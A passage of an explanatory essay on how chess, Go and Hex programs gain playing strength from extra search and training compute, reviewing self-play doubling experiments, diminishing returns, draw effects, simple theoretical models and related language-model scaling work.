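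All of these multipliers are for a program that gets more thinking time while the human's stays fixed. People disagree about whether the desktop programs of 1997 were already "superhuman but slow", largely because they make different assumptions about how long the human has to think. Some argue that a desktop program with hours per move would have beaten a grandmaster with minutes. Others point to correspondence chess, where both sides have days per move and humans kept beating computers, probably for some years after Deep Blue's victory. Both arguments can be right if humans gained more from extra time than programs did.

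Leela's developers run a version of the program that starts without one of its rooks, a handicap large enough to give strong humans a chance. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares this version's results at two speeds, which gives a rough measure of how much humans gain from slower games.

| Time per player | Opponents' average rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance |
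|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 2,714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2,909 |
| 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move | 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2,321 |

Leela's performance was 588 points lower in the classical games than in blitz. The developers attribute the drop to humans playing better with more time, and note that the usual estimate of the difference between blitz and classical chess is about 500 points. In a 60-move game, the classical time control gives a player 24 times as long, or 4.6 doublings. Humans therefore gain about 110 points per doubling by the usual estimate and 128 by Leela's results. The 128 figure is less reliable because the blitz opponents were among the world's top 50 players, while the classical opponents were much weaker. Playing with an extra rook may also reward careful thought more than an ordinary game does.

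Either figure is about twice the 50 to 70 points that a doubling was worth to the old engines, and this changes the multiplier. Suppose that with equal time the human leads by G points. Humans gain h points per doubling of time, and the program gains c. If both clocks then become T times as long, the human's lead grows to

lead = G + (h − c) × log₂(T)

and to draw level, the program needs 2^(lead / c) times as long as the human. With h at 110 and c at 55, every doubling of both clocks adds 55 points to the human's lead, and so doubles the multiplier. A program that was exactly equal to a human at blitz would be 252 points behind in a classical game, and would need 24 times the human's thinking time to draw level. Compared with its own blitz play, it would be using 576 times as much search.

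Humans search selectively, which probably explains the difference. A strong player with more time follows a few important lines much further, while the old programs looked at almost every line, so each additional move of depth multiplied their work several times. Modern programs prune far more heavily, and those that gain as much as a human from each doubling of thinking time would not fall behind at longer time controls.

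The formula can't be extended from classical chess to days per move. If humans kept gaining 110 points per doubling, a player of Carlsen's strength who spent eight hours on a move instead of two minutes would improve by about 870 points, to 3,750, which is higher than Stockfish's current rating of 3,652. It is hard to believe that any unaided human has played at that level, so the gain per doubling must shrink somewhere between two minutes and eight hours. Correspondence chess can no longer show where, because its main international federation allows players to consult engines.

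## How fast do the gains from extra search shrink?

Thousands of games between a chess program and a copy of itself that searches more can show how the gain from extra search shrinks, which correspondence chess can't. *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* (Laskos, 2013) reports the longest series of such matches. It tested Houdini 3, one of the strongest chess programs at the time, with one copy examining twice as many positions per move as the other.

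| Positions per move | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 3,862 | 786 | 352 | 303 | 303 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 3,713 | 913 | 374 | 280 | 583 |
| 16,000 against 8,000 | 3,399 | 1,165 | 436 | 237 | 820 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 3,151 | 1,374 | 474 | 208 | 1,028 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 2,862 | 1,641 | 494 | 179 | 1,207 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | 2,613 | 1,881 | 501 | 156 | 1,363 |
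| 256,000 against 128,000 | 942 | 855 | 201 | 136 | 1,499 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 900 | 930 | 166 | 134 | 1,633 |
| 1,024,000 against 512,000 | 806 | 1,026 | 167 | 115 | 1,748 |
| 2,048,000 against 1,024,000 | 344 | 572 | 83 | 93 | 1,841 |
| 4,096,000 against 2,048,000 | 307 | 607 | 85 | 79 | 1,920 |
| 8,192,000 against 4,096,000 | 290 | 640 | 70 | 78 | 1,998 |

The gain falls from 303 points to 78. The last two gains are almost equal, which might suggest that the decline has stopped, but each comes from about 1,000 games and has a margin of error of about 13 points. The gain could easily still be falling. Laskos summarizes the series with a rule of thumb:

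Elo gain from doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

The rule fits best if N is the smaller of the two searches, which gives 313 points for the first match and 78 for the last. Laskos used a similar curve to estimate a gain of about 55 points per doubling at 40 moves in 40 minutes on one processor core, and 45 at 40 moves in two hours. Both figures are extrapolations, because even his longest games were much faster than these time limits. The 55-point estimate is close to the 58 points that Alsakka measured with a small network and tree search.

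In a 2016 series with longer thinking times, *Doubling of time control*, the forum member fastgm played the program Komodo 9.3 against itself and doubled its time eight times, from about 0.2 to 50 seconds per move. Each match had 3,000 games, and the last one took 5,700 hours of computing. The successive doublings gained 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points.

### Why the early experiments found a straight line

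Ken Thompson pioneered this kind of experiment in the early 1980s with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. He set how many plies, or moves by one side, each copy searched ahead. Each extra ply added an average of 246 points in his first experiment and 217 in a second with Joe Condon. If an extra ply multiplied the number of positions by about 5.5, a common assumption at the time, Belle gained 90 to 100 points per doubling of positions searched. The gain hardly seemed to shrink up to nine plies.

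In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) collected the experiments that followed and added his own, with the commercial program Fritz 6. The programs played copies of themselves that differed only in search depth, time or speed. The one exception was that Hitech also played Lotech, a version of it with less chess knowledge.

| Program | Year | What differed | Games in total | Games per match | Elo gain |
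|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | depth, 3 to 8 plies | 100 | 20 | 246 per ply |
| Belle | 1983 | depth, 4 to 9 plies | 300 | 20 | 217 per ply |
| TechMate | 1988 | time | 6,882 | 32 or more | 156 per doubling |
| Hitech | 1990 | depth, 4 to 9 plies | 1,056, with Lotech | 16 | 195 per ply |
| Lotech | 1990 | depth, 4 to 9 plies | 1,056, with Hitech | 16 | 232 per ply |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | number of processors | 450 | 50 | 109 per doubling |
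| Phoenix | 1996 | depth, up to 9 plies | 120 | 20 | 228 per ply |
| The Turk | 1997 | depth, 3 to 9 plies | 480 | 80 | 200 per ply |
| Fritz 6 | 2000 | depth, 5 to 12 plies | 14,650 | 1,050 to 3,000 | 169, falling to 84 per ply |

Heinz's main criticism of the earlier work is that the matches were too short. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible at 95% confidence with any rating lead between about 45 and 490 points, so a gain that halved during such an experiment could easily go unnoticed. Heinz estimated that detecting the decline takes at least 1,000 games per match.

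Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) offered another explanation in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*. In chess, a program that searched one ply deeper than its opponent scored roughly 80% at every depth, while in Othello and checkers the benefit of each extra ply fell. They argued that the benefit falls in chess too, but that programs searching up to nine plies make so many errors that they hide the decline. A long game full of mistakes gives the deeper program many chances to win, even if its advantage on each move is shrinking. In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) also call the straight-line relationship between search depth and playing strength misleading.

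Heinz welcomed the attempt to understand the problem but wasn't convinced that these claims would survive a proper statistical test. Fierz (2003) writes in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994* that even the checkers matches had only 40 games each, too few for a significant result, although his own repetition supported the conclusion.

In chess, the gains from extra search clearly shrank for at least one program, Fritz 6. The seventh ply added 169 points, the ninth 118 and the twelfth 84. Heinz could say with 95% confidence that the gains were smaller at the greatest depths than at the shallowest, but not exactly how much smaller. Komodo's results show the same trend at greater depths. Each doubling of its time added almost two plies throughout, but the gain per ply fell from about 73 points at a depth of 17 to 27 at a depth of 30. Plies in different programs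 aren't strictly comparable, because modern programs cut off many lines early and follow others further.

### More draws, fewer points

As both sides searched more, draws in Houdini's matches rose from 16% to 64% of games, while the deeper copy still lost only 7% to 10%. Heinz found the same pattern in Fritz, where draws rose from 30% to 52% and losses stayed near 11%. At higher search levels, the deeper program turns fewer of its advantages into wins, but it doesn't lose more often.

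Counting only decisive games removes the effect of draws. The copy of Houdini that searched deeper won 11 games for every loss in the first match, 5.2 in the sixth and 4.1 in the twelfth. Those ratios equal Elo leads of 416, 287 and 247 points. Between the sixth and twelfth matches, the Elo gain with draws included halved from 156 to 78, but the lead in decisive games fell by only 14%. Draws therefore explain most of the later decline, but much less of the early one.

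Smaller Elo gains don't mean that the moves have stopped improving. In the discussion of the fastgm results, the chess programmer Dann Corbit called the decline a flaw of the Elo model, because an engine that thinks for an hour clearly chooses better moves than one that thinks for a second. But draws still affect how much search an engine needs to score 90% against a given opponent, however good its moves are.

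Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the program's developers, shows how strongly draws affect the measurement. The developers played Stockfish 17 against the older Stockfish 14, and gave the older version up to eight times as much time. They ran the test with ordinary openings and with unbalanced ones, which give one side an advantage and so lead to fewer draws. They played each opening twice with colors reversed, and calculated a second measure of strength by comparing how many of these pairs each program won, ignoring tied pairs. Its points aren't Elo points, but its rate of decline can be compared with Elo's.

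| Stockfish 17's time per game | Openings | Elo gain per doubling for Stockfish 14 | Gain by pairs of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | unbalanced | 61 | 67 |
| 10 seconds | ordinary | 41 | 64 |
| 60 seconds | unbalanced | 39 | 57 |
| 60 seconds | ordinary | 21 | 52 |

Both programs also received a small increment per move, and each match had about 70,000 games. With ordinary openings, the Elo gain halves as the time rises from 10 to 60 seconds, while the gain measured by pairs falls by only a fifth. The choice of openings alone changes the Elo gain by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. An older test of Stockfish against itself with ordinary openings gave 73 points per doubling at 60 seconds, so the gain per doubling varies between tests even for one engine.

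The same matches show directly, without any Elo formula, how much more time an older program needs to equal a newer one. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 when Stockfish 17 has 10 seconds, and about 16 times as much when Stockfish 17 has 60 seconds. The developers had to estimate the 16 because Stockfish 14 was still behind with 8 times as much time.

Extra computation helps about as much whether it comes from more time or more processor cores. In 3,000 games reported in *Stockfish 8*, a copy of the engine on two cores scored 49% against a copy with one core and twice the time, and 85% of the games were draws.

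### How far away is perfect play?

Gains must also shrink as a program approaches perfect play, because fewer mistakes remain to correct. In *Truth From Zero?*, Kenneth Regan puts the rating of perfect chess at no more than 3,500 to 3,600. He assumes that a 2017 champion program, with a little randomness in its choice of moves, would score at least 10% to 15% against any opponent, even a perfect one. At the time, Stockfish was rated 3,226 on the list he considers closest to the human scale. An opponent that scores 85% to 90% against it would be rated 301 to 382 points higher, at 3,527 to 3,608.

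Peter Gerdes objected in the comments that a perfect player usually has several moves that preserve the result, so it could choose the one most likely to lead its opponent into a mistake and score more than a player that only avoids errors. Regan replied that a program scoring over 90% against the randomized Stockfish 8 would refute his assumption. Later versions of Stockfish may have done so, at least in fast games. In a tournament among Stockfish versions with ordinary openings, Stockfish 15 was rated 468 to 564 points above Stockfish 8, which implies a score of 94% to 96%. But these games lasted only seconds, and longer ones would produce more draws.

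Extending the curve of gains until it flattens gives very different ceilings:

- Laskos got 4,870 points from the Houdini matches, on the scale of CCRL, a rating list for chess programs. That is 1,700 points above Houdini's rating at 40 moves in 40 minutes.
- His own rule of thumb gives only about 4,540 to 4,590, as another forum member, Ajedrecista, calculated.
- Ajedrecista's curve for Komodo levels off less than 100 points above its result at 50 seconds per move.
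- In *Doubling of time control*, Laskos put the point at which Komodo gains nothing more, and draws every game against itself, at 3,700 to 3,800 on CCRL.
- In *Elo Increase per Doubling*, the chess programmer Don Dailey arrived at about 4,210. He called the exercise "just for fun" and warned that chess skill isn't transitive and that his formula might be wrong.

The curves agree where there are measurements but diverge by over a thousand points beyond them, so we can't use them to determine how far today's programs are from perfect play. A program that draws every game against itself may still be beatable, since both copies can share weaknesses.

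Mistakes in chess endgames can be counted directly because computers have solved every position with up to seven pieces. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021) tested Leela Chess Zero on one move in each of 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A strong Leela network made 47,586 mistakes without search, 714 with 400 simulations, 249 with 800 and 89 with 1,600. Each doubling from 400 simulations removed almost two thirds of the remaining mistakes, but the first removed 465 and the second only 160 because there were fewer left to remove.

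An early, weak network made about 80,000 mistakes even with 1,600 simulations, more than the strong network made without any search. Doubling its search removed only about a third of its mistakes. Search occasionally replaced the raw network's winning move with a drawing one, because the network misjudged positions further down the tree.

In Go, search can stop helping well short of perfection. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, tested KataGo on 22 difficult endgame puzzles that an exact solver can answer. A strong network solved 58% without search and 74% with 100 visits per move. As they doubled the visits ten times, to 102,400, the success rate rose and then declined. In one puzzle, KataGo never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits, and after 25,600 visits it spent nearly all its search on a losing move. The network couldn't distinguish the winning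 positions from the losing ones, so more visits reinforced its error.

These puzzles are unusually hard, and the set is small. In an easier collection of endgames, KataGo with 500 visits kept its win in 90.8% of winning positions when playing against the solver. Still, a flat curve can mean either that a program plays nearly perfectly or that it has reached the limit of its evaluation.

### Does deeper search still change the move?

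Extra search can help only if it changes the move the program chooses. Several researchers have therefore had programs search test positions to increasing depths and recorded how often the chosen move changes. If returns diminish mainly because the move changes less often, that rate should fall with depth.

The evidence is mixed. In tests on 347 positions, the program Crafty chose a new best move at a nearly constant rate, 15% to 17% of the time, with each extra ply between depths 9 and 14. Heinz's program DarkThought still did so about 15% of the time at 16 plies. But Schröder (2002) reported in *The law of diminishing returns* that his program Rebel did so less than 2% of the time from 16 plies on.

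Schröder's statistics came from Rebel's running record rather than a fixed set of test positions. A program reaches great depth most easily in simple positions, where the best move is often obvious, so his sample may contain many of those. Guid and Bratko (2007) analyzed more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games with three programs and found that the decline depends on both the value of the position and the quality of the program's evaluation.

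Gains can shrink even if extra search keeps changing the program's choice of move at a constant rate. Many of these changes replace one adequate move with another, which wins no extra games. The share of such changes probably grows as programs improve.

### How much do matches between copies overstate the gain?

Two copies of a program evaluate positions in the same way, so the copy that searches deeper finds nearly everything its opponent finds, plus a little more, which is ideal for turning a small advantage into wins. A different opponent has its own strengths and weaknesses, and extra search may not help much against those.

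Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo, found a similar effect with a material handicap. In *13 years of computer chess*, he reports that Komodo, playing without a knight, scored only three draws in 404 games against an older version of itself. The knight was therefore worth well over 1,000 Elo points, at least 1.4 times the roughly 700 it was worth against unrelated engines. However, the conditions of the two tests differed, and Kaufman thought results against a weaker version of the same program probably predict results against humans better.

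The earlier results for extra search also suggest inflation, but the amount varies. Leela's gain per doubling was 1.4 times as large in DeepMind's tournament as against programs on Lichess. Pachi's gain was at least six times as large against other Go programs as against people, although its inefficient cluster explains part of that difference.

Nobody can measure the effect in games between people and today's best chess engines. According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, humans can't win or draw enough games to give Stockfish a rating on the human scale. A ratio of 1.4 is therefore only a rough guide, and it would reduce Houdini's last measured gain from 78 points to about 55.

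### Adding up the doublings

If the gain per doubling were constant, these differences would change the multiplier as follows. The 120-point column uses Jones's rule of thumb from Hex.

| Rating gap | 120 points per doubling | 78 points per doubling | 55 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 400 | 10 | 35 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 320 | 7,200 | 300,000 |

The choice of rate changes the multiplier by a factor of 15 for a gap of 400 points, and by a factor of more than 900 for a gap of 1,000 points.

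When the gain per doubling shrinks as search increases, the table of Houdini's matches gives a better estimate than assuming a constant gain. Suppose Houdini examines 256,000 positions per move and needs 400 more points. The next three doublings add 134, 115 and 93 points, or 342 in total. The fourth would add 79, so the remaining 58 points take 73% of a doubling. Houdini therefore needs 3.73 doublings, or 13 times as much search. At a constant 134 points per doubling, it would need 8 times as much.

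For a gap of 1,000 points, the error is far larger. The five measured doublings above 256,000 positions add only 499 points. By Laskos's rule of thumb, the other 501 would take about 9.6 more doublings, so closing the whole gap would take roughly 24,000 times as much search, compared with 176 times at the constant rate.

The same method gives a rough multiplier for reaching the level of the best humans. Houdini 3 was rated about 3,170 on CCRL at 40 moves in 40 minutes, when it examined about 65 million positions per move. On the same curve, it would match Carlsen's record rating of 2,882 at about 3.7 million positions per move. A copy playing 400 points below that level would need about 14 times as much search to reach it. Scoring 90% against a player of Carlsen's strength would take a further 60-fold increase.

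This calculation treats CCRL ratings as equivalent to human ratings, but Regan's comparison suggests that they are about 200 points too high. With that correction, Houdini would match Carlsen at about 24 million positions. The first multiplier then rises to 30 and the second to about 210, because the same 400 and 382 points lie on a flatter part of the curve. If extra search also helps Houdini less against people than against copies of itself, both multipliers are higher still.

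## Why does strength grow with the logarithm of compute?

Over a tenfold or hundredfold range of search, each doubling often adds a nearly constant amount to a program's rating, though the gain eventually shrinks. Within that range, the rating grows roughly with the logarithm of compute. Two simple models would produce such growth. One treats a game as a contest to draw the highest random number, and the other counts the positions in a game tree.

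### The random-draw model

Jones credits the random-draw model to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If player A draws *a* numbers and player B draws *b*, each of the *a* + *b* numbers is equally likely to be the highest. A holds *a* of them, so

probability that A wins = a / (a + b)

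The distribution of the numbers doesn't matter, as long as both players draw from the same one and ties are impossible. A's odds of winning are *a* to *b*, and every 400 Elo points multiply the odds by ten, so

A's lead in Elo points = 400 × log₁₀(a / b)

Multiplying compute by ten therefore adds 400 points, and doubling it adds 120, whether the increase is from one draw to two or from one million to two million.

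Jones suggests that a Hex agent may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the agent whose best strategy is better wins. He calls this model's resemblance to his results serendipity. The match isn't exact, since his fit gives a gain of about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, a quarter more than the model predicts.

Search also differs from random drawing because each simulation uses the results of earlier ones to decide where to look, which should make it worth more than an independent draw. But all the simulations rely on the same network and can repeat its errors, which makes them worth less. Compared with 120 points per doubling, KataGo's measured gain was about twice as large and Leela's about half as large, while Houdini's started well above 120 and ended well below it.

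In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a chess program played the same Stockfish opponent at two search levels, with 100 games at each. It scored 49.5% with 10,000 searches per move and 73% with 100,000. Ten times as much search therefore added 176 Elo points, less than half of the predicted 400. Even allowing for the margins of error at both levels, the gain is unlikely to be above about 260.

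The prediction is still a useful baseline. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares AI agents' progress on open-ended tasks to a slope of 400 rating points per tenfold increase in compute, which is what an agent would gain by making independent attempts and keeping the best. An agent whose rating rises more slowly gets less from its compute than it would from starting over repeatedly.

### When the opponent is a task

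In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton applies the same idea to tasks. He draws one set of numbers for an AI system and another for the difficulty of the task's parts. The system succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest, meaning it can handle the hardest part. Hilton assumes that the number of draws for a task is proportional to how long the task takes a human, so doubling a task's length should halve the odds of success.

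Hilton checked this against data from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The model predicts that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. If each doubling divides the odds by 2^β, this means β is 1. For 14 language models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, β ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, so each doubling divided the odds by between 1.6 and 2.2. For humans, β was only 0.56. Hilton points out that errors in the measured task lengths would push β below 1.

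These results support the assumption about tasks, but they don't test whether a system's number of draws grows in proportion to its compute. Hilton also notes that a system can fail on an easier part of the task, which his model ignores.

A commenter on the post compared the prediction with the history of computer chess. If compute doubles every 18 months, it doubles 6.7 times in ten years, which the prediction converts to a gain of 800 Elo points. The commenter found this somewhat higher than the historical gains, though close to the fastest progress on record. The comparison isn't strong evidence, because it relied on a chart that GPT-5 made at the commenter's request. Part of the historical progress also came from better software, so the gain from hardware alone was even smaller.

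### Looking further down the tree

The other explanation starts from the number of positions a program has to examine. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one ply ahead means examining 35 positions, two plies 1,225 and three plies 42,875. With *b* moves per position, a search of *d* plies costs about b^d positions. Turned around, a budget of N positions reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b

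Depth therefore grows with the logarithm of compute, because every additional ply multiplies the work by *b*.

Programs reduce *b* by skipping moves. *Research Re* (2024), a study of game-tree search, explains how the standard method, alpha-beta pruning, does this without changing the result. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the opponent's other replies to that move. In the best case, it examines roughly the square root of the full number of positions, as if each position had 5.9 moves instead of 35. A neural network can narrow the search further by proposing only a few plausible moves, though the search may then miss a good one.

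| Moves examined | Work multiplied per extra ply | Depth with 1.5 million positions | Doublings per extra ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 35 | 4 plies | 5.1 |
| Alpha-beta pruning, best case | 5.9 | 8 plies | 2.6 |
| Three moves proposed by a network | 3 | 13 plies | 1.6 |

Better pruning reduces the compute needed for each extra ply, but depth still grows with the logarithm of compute. To predict ratings from this, we also have to assume that every extra ply adds the same number of rating points, which doesn't follow from the size of the tree.

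In Komodo's matches, search depth grew steadily with each doubling of thinking time, which supports the tree argument. But the gain per ply fell by more than half, which does not support the added assumption that each ply adds the same amount of strength.

The assumption would hold if each ply removed a constant share of a program's mistakes and the odds of winning depended only on the ratio of the two sides' mistakes. For example, if each ply halved a program's mistakes, and a side that made half as many mistakes as its opponent won at odds of two to one, every ply would add 120 points. Leela's mistakes in simple endgames did fall by a roughly constant share with each doubling of search. But the second condition fails in chess, because draws become more common as both sides make fewer mistakes.

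In some games, deeper search makes play worse, an effect called lookahead pathology. A program that takes the best of many uncertain evaluations tends to pick one that is too high, and each additional ply can add to the error. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), which dates from 1985, compared two evaluation functions in the same program. Deeper search made the program play worse when it could recognize wins only at the very end of the game, but not when it could recognize them earlier.

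*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarizes later work by Nau and colleagues, who found the effect strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighboring positions, and evaluations that take only a few distinct values. It isn't widespread in real games, but it can occur in parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a seed-sowing game. Whether an extra ply improves play therefore depends on the game and the evaluation, and even where it does, the gain may not be constant.

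The number of moves per position also seems to matter less than the tree argument suggests. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four, which has at most 7 moves per position, and Pentago, which has up to 288. With the maximum number of moves at each position, searching one ply deeper takes nearly three times as many doublings of compute in Pentago as in Connect Four. Yet as compute increased, the agents' ratings rose at almost the same rate in both games.

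Pentago games last about 17 moves instead of 25, so each ply may be worth somewhat more, but probably not three times as much. A trained network may also narrow both games to a similar number of plausible moves. The evidence is indirect because Neumann and Gros varied training compute and kept the search at 300 simulations per move.

### Is logarithmic growth slow?

The Elo scale is itself logarithmic. Behind it is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive number γ for its playing strength. A player with strength γ₁ scores γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂) on average against a player with strength γ₂. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Toby Ord compares this with each player putting tickets into a hat and a single random ticket deciding the winner. Elo ratings are simply

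Elo = 400 × log₁₀(γ)

plus an arbitrary constant. Neumann and Gros point out that a straight line in Elo therefore means a power law in playing strength. If each tenfold increase in compute C adds *s* Elo points, then

γ ∝ C^α, where α = s / 400

The random-draw model gives α = 1, so doubling the compute doubles playing strength. With α below 1, returns diminish even on the strength scale, and with α above 1 they increase. All three cases are straight lines when Elo is plotted against the logarithm of compute, which is why Ord prefers the original strength scale.

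The choice of scale also affects how researchers describe progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) classifies playing strength in games as a power law in compute, but describes gains from test-time compute as linear in the logarithm of compute, which means each equal improvement takes a larger addition of compute than the last. The descriptions differ partly because the first concerns playing strength and the second concerns metrics such as the percentage of correct answers.

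On either scale, however, multiplying the odds of winning by *k* takes k^(1/α) times the compute.

| Case | Kind of compute | α | Compute to double the odds | Compute to go from a 50% to a 90% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-draw model | any | 1 | ×2 | ×9 |
| KataGo, 8 to 512 visits | search | 2.0 | ×1.4 | ×3 |
| Hex | training | 1.3 | ×1.7 | ×5.4 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | training | 0.55 | ×3.5 | ×54 |
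| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | search | 0.44 | ×4.8 | ×150 |

Neumann and Gros don't know why their α is less than half the value for Hex. They suggest that the difference may come from the games or from the network designs, since Jones varied both the depth and width of his networks and they varied only the width.

Even in the random-draw model, repeated improvements require more and more search. If one minute of search gives even odds against a fixed opponent, two minutes give odds of 2 to 1, four minutes give 4 to 1, and about 17 hours give roughly 1,000 to 1.

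### Where the curves flatten

Gains from search can level off, but neither model has a useful ceiling. The random-draw model adds 120 points per doubling forever, and the model with a fixed gain per ply adds them until the search reaches the end of the game, which is out of reach in chess and Go. Jones's Hex agents, however, have S-shaped rating curves, and *AlphaViT* (2024) found a plateau in Connect Four. Its Monte Carlo tree search improved substantially between 10 and 1,600 simulations per move, but raising the number to 3,200 added nothing, and raising it to 6,400 added only about 30 points.

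A small change gives the random-draw model a ceiling as well. Suppose each number drawn has a 1% chance of being the highest possible, and a game is tied if both players draw that number.

| Numbers drawn by each player | Tied games | Elo gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | under 1% | 120 |
| 100 against 50 | 25% | 112 |
| 200 against 100 | 55% | 88 |
| 400 against 200 | 85% | 41 |
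| 800 against 400 | 98% | 6 |

The gain stays near 120 points at first, then drops sharply as ties become more common, much as draws did in the chess matches. But in this model, the stronger player's wins per loss rise from 2.4 with 100 numbers against 50 to 8 with 400 against 200, while Houdini's fell from 11 to 4. A shared ceiling therefore can't be the only reason Houdini's gains shrank.

An S-shaped curve doesn't always indicate a limit on strength. As a program gets more compute against a fixed opponent, its score follows an S-shape even when its rating rises in a straight line, because the score can't exceed 100%. The same applies to the percentage of problems that a language model solves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits S-shaped curves to such percentages during training, with constants for the upper limit, the steepness and the compute at which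 half of the gain has occurred. Jones's curves are stronger evidence of a ceiling because they level off in Elo, which has no built-in maximum.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted one of these Hex curves with a more flexible formula. With a single bend, it is

rating = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the test-time compute, and a is the limit that the rating approaches as compute grows. The constant b sets the distance from that limit, c₀ sets the slope before the bend, and c₁ sets how much the slope changes at the bend. The constant d sets the bend's position, and f sets its sharpness.

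The agent had a small network with two layers of 128 units. Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to the smaller searches and report that it accurately predicted the larger ones. But one agent in one game is a limited test of a formula with six constants, and Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough bends, the formula can fit any smooth curve.

Their experiments on arithmetic show a more serious limitation. When they trained a network to add four-digit numbers, its learning curve bent at about 415 training examples, but they could not predict the rest of the curve without results from training on at least 720. Similarly, measurements from the steep part of a search curve may not show where it will flatten.

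### Theories of repeated attempts

Most recent theory on language models concerns a simpler form of search, in which a model attempts each problem many times and succeeds if any attempt is correct. This requires a verifier that recognizes the correct answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k, far faster than a power law. At p = 10%, ten attempts all fail 35% of the time, and a hundred all fail about once in 38,000 cases.

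*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the average over many problems improves much more slowly. When the Pythia language models made more attempts at 128 mathematics problems, their failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, but the average failure rate followed a power law. The easy problems are soon solved, leaving very hard ones that each take an enormous number of attempts.

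If the problems' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1 / (k + 1). The odds of success are then k to 1, the same as in the random-draw model with k draws for the model and one for the problem, so ten times as many attempts add 400 Elo points against the problem set. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−b) if the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Once failures are rare, ten times as many attempts then add about 400 × b points, so the gain is smaller when very hard problems are more common.

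*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a similar result in a simple linear model with a perfect verifier. Once training has removed the model's systematic error, the hard cases alone determine how fast failures decline.

If each answer receives a score instead of a pass or fail, the distribution of scores matters too. If scores are spread evenly up to a maximum, the best of N answers levels off near that maximum. If there is no maximum and higher scores become exponentially rarer, each doubling of N raises the average best score by nearly the same amount. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) uses the upper end of the distribution to predict how much more sampling will help.

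*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models reasoning as a partly random path through a network of skills. From this model, it derives that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. It also derives the effects of choosing the best of several answers or taking a majority vote. These results match known patterns, but simpler theories match them too, so the agreement doesn't establish that language models reason this way.

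The game tree may matter in a different way for training compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that the frequency of a board position falls as a power of its popularity rank, because early positions recur in many games while later ones spread over many branches. AlphaZero networks reach lower errors on common positions than on rare ones. When Neumann and Gros made the agents' choice of moves more or less random, the distribution of positions and the rate of improvement with network size changed together, though not in the proportion that an existing theory of language models predicts. They know of no complete theory of such scaling in reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), there is no universal law for test-time compute either, because the methods work in different ways and their results depend on the difficulty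 of the problems and the accuracy of the feedback.

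## How much training compute can search replace?

A developer can also make a program stronger by using the extra compute for training. Measuring how far one kind of compute can replace the other requires varying both in the same game, as Jones did in his study of Hex.

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple enough to run thousands of games in parallel on one graphics processor, and a larger board makes the game harder. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from one layer of a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved copies of each model during training, which gave him 2,800 agents, and had every pair of agents for the same board size play 1,024 games. The agents searched 64 nodes per move, both in training and in these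 games.

Jones set the zero point of his ratings at perfect play, using MoHex, an older program that never errs on boards up to 9×9. His best agents scored about even with MoHex over 128 games. The ratings therefore have a known ceiling, unlike ratings in chess and Go. But they include no human players, so we can't tell from the study how much compute separates human from superhuman Hex.

On each board, ratings start at random play, climb steadily with training compute and level off at perfect play. During the climb, ten times as much compute adds about 500 Elo points. Increasing the board size by one step multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. On the 9×9 board, random play is about 2,000 Elo points below perfect play.

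Jones worried that intransitive results might have distorted the ratings, so he also had each agent play 64,000 games against a single top agent. The results were noisier but had the same shape, with a slope of about 600 points instead of 500.

### From the training slope to the search slope

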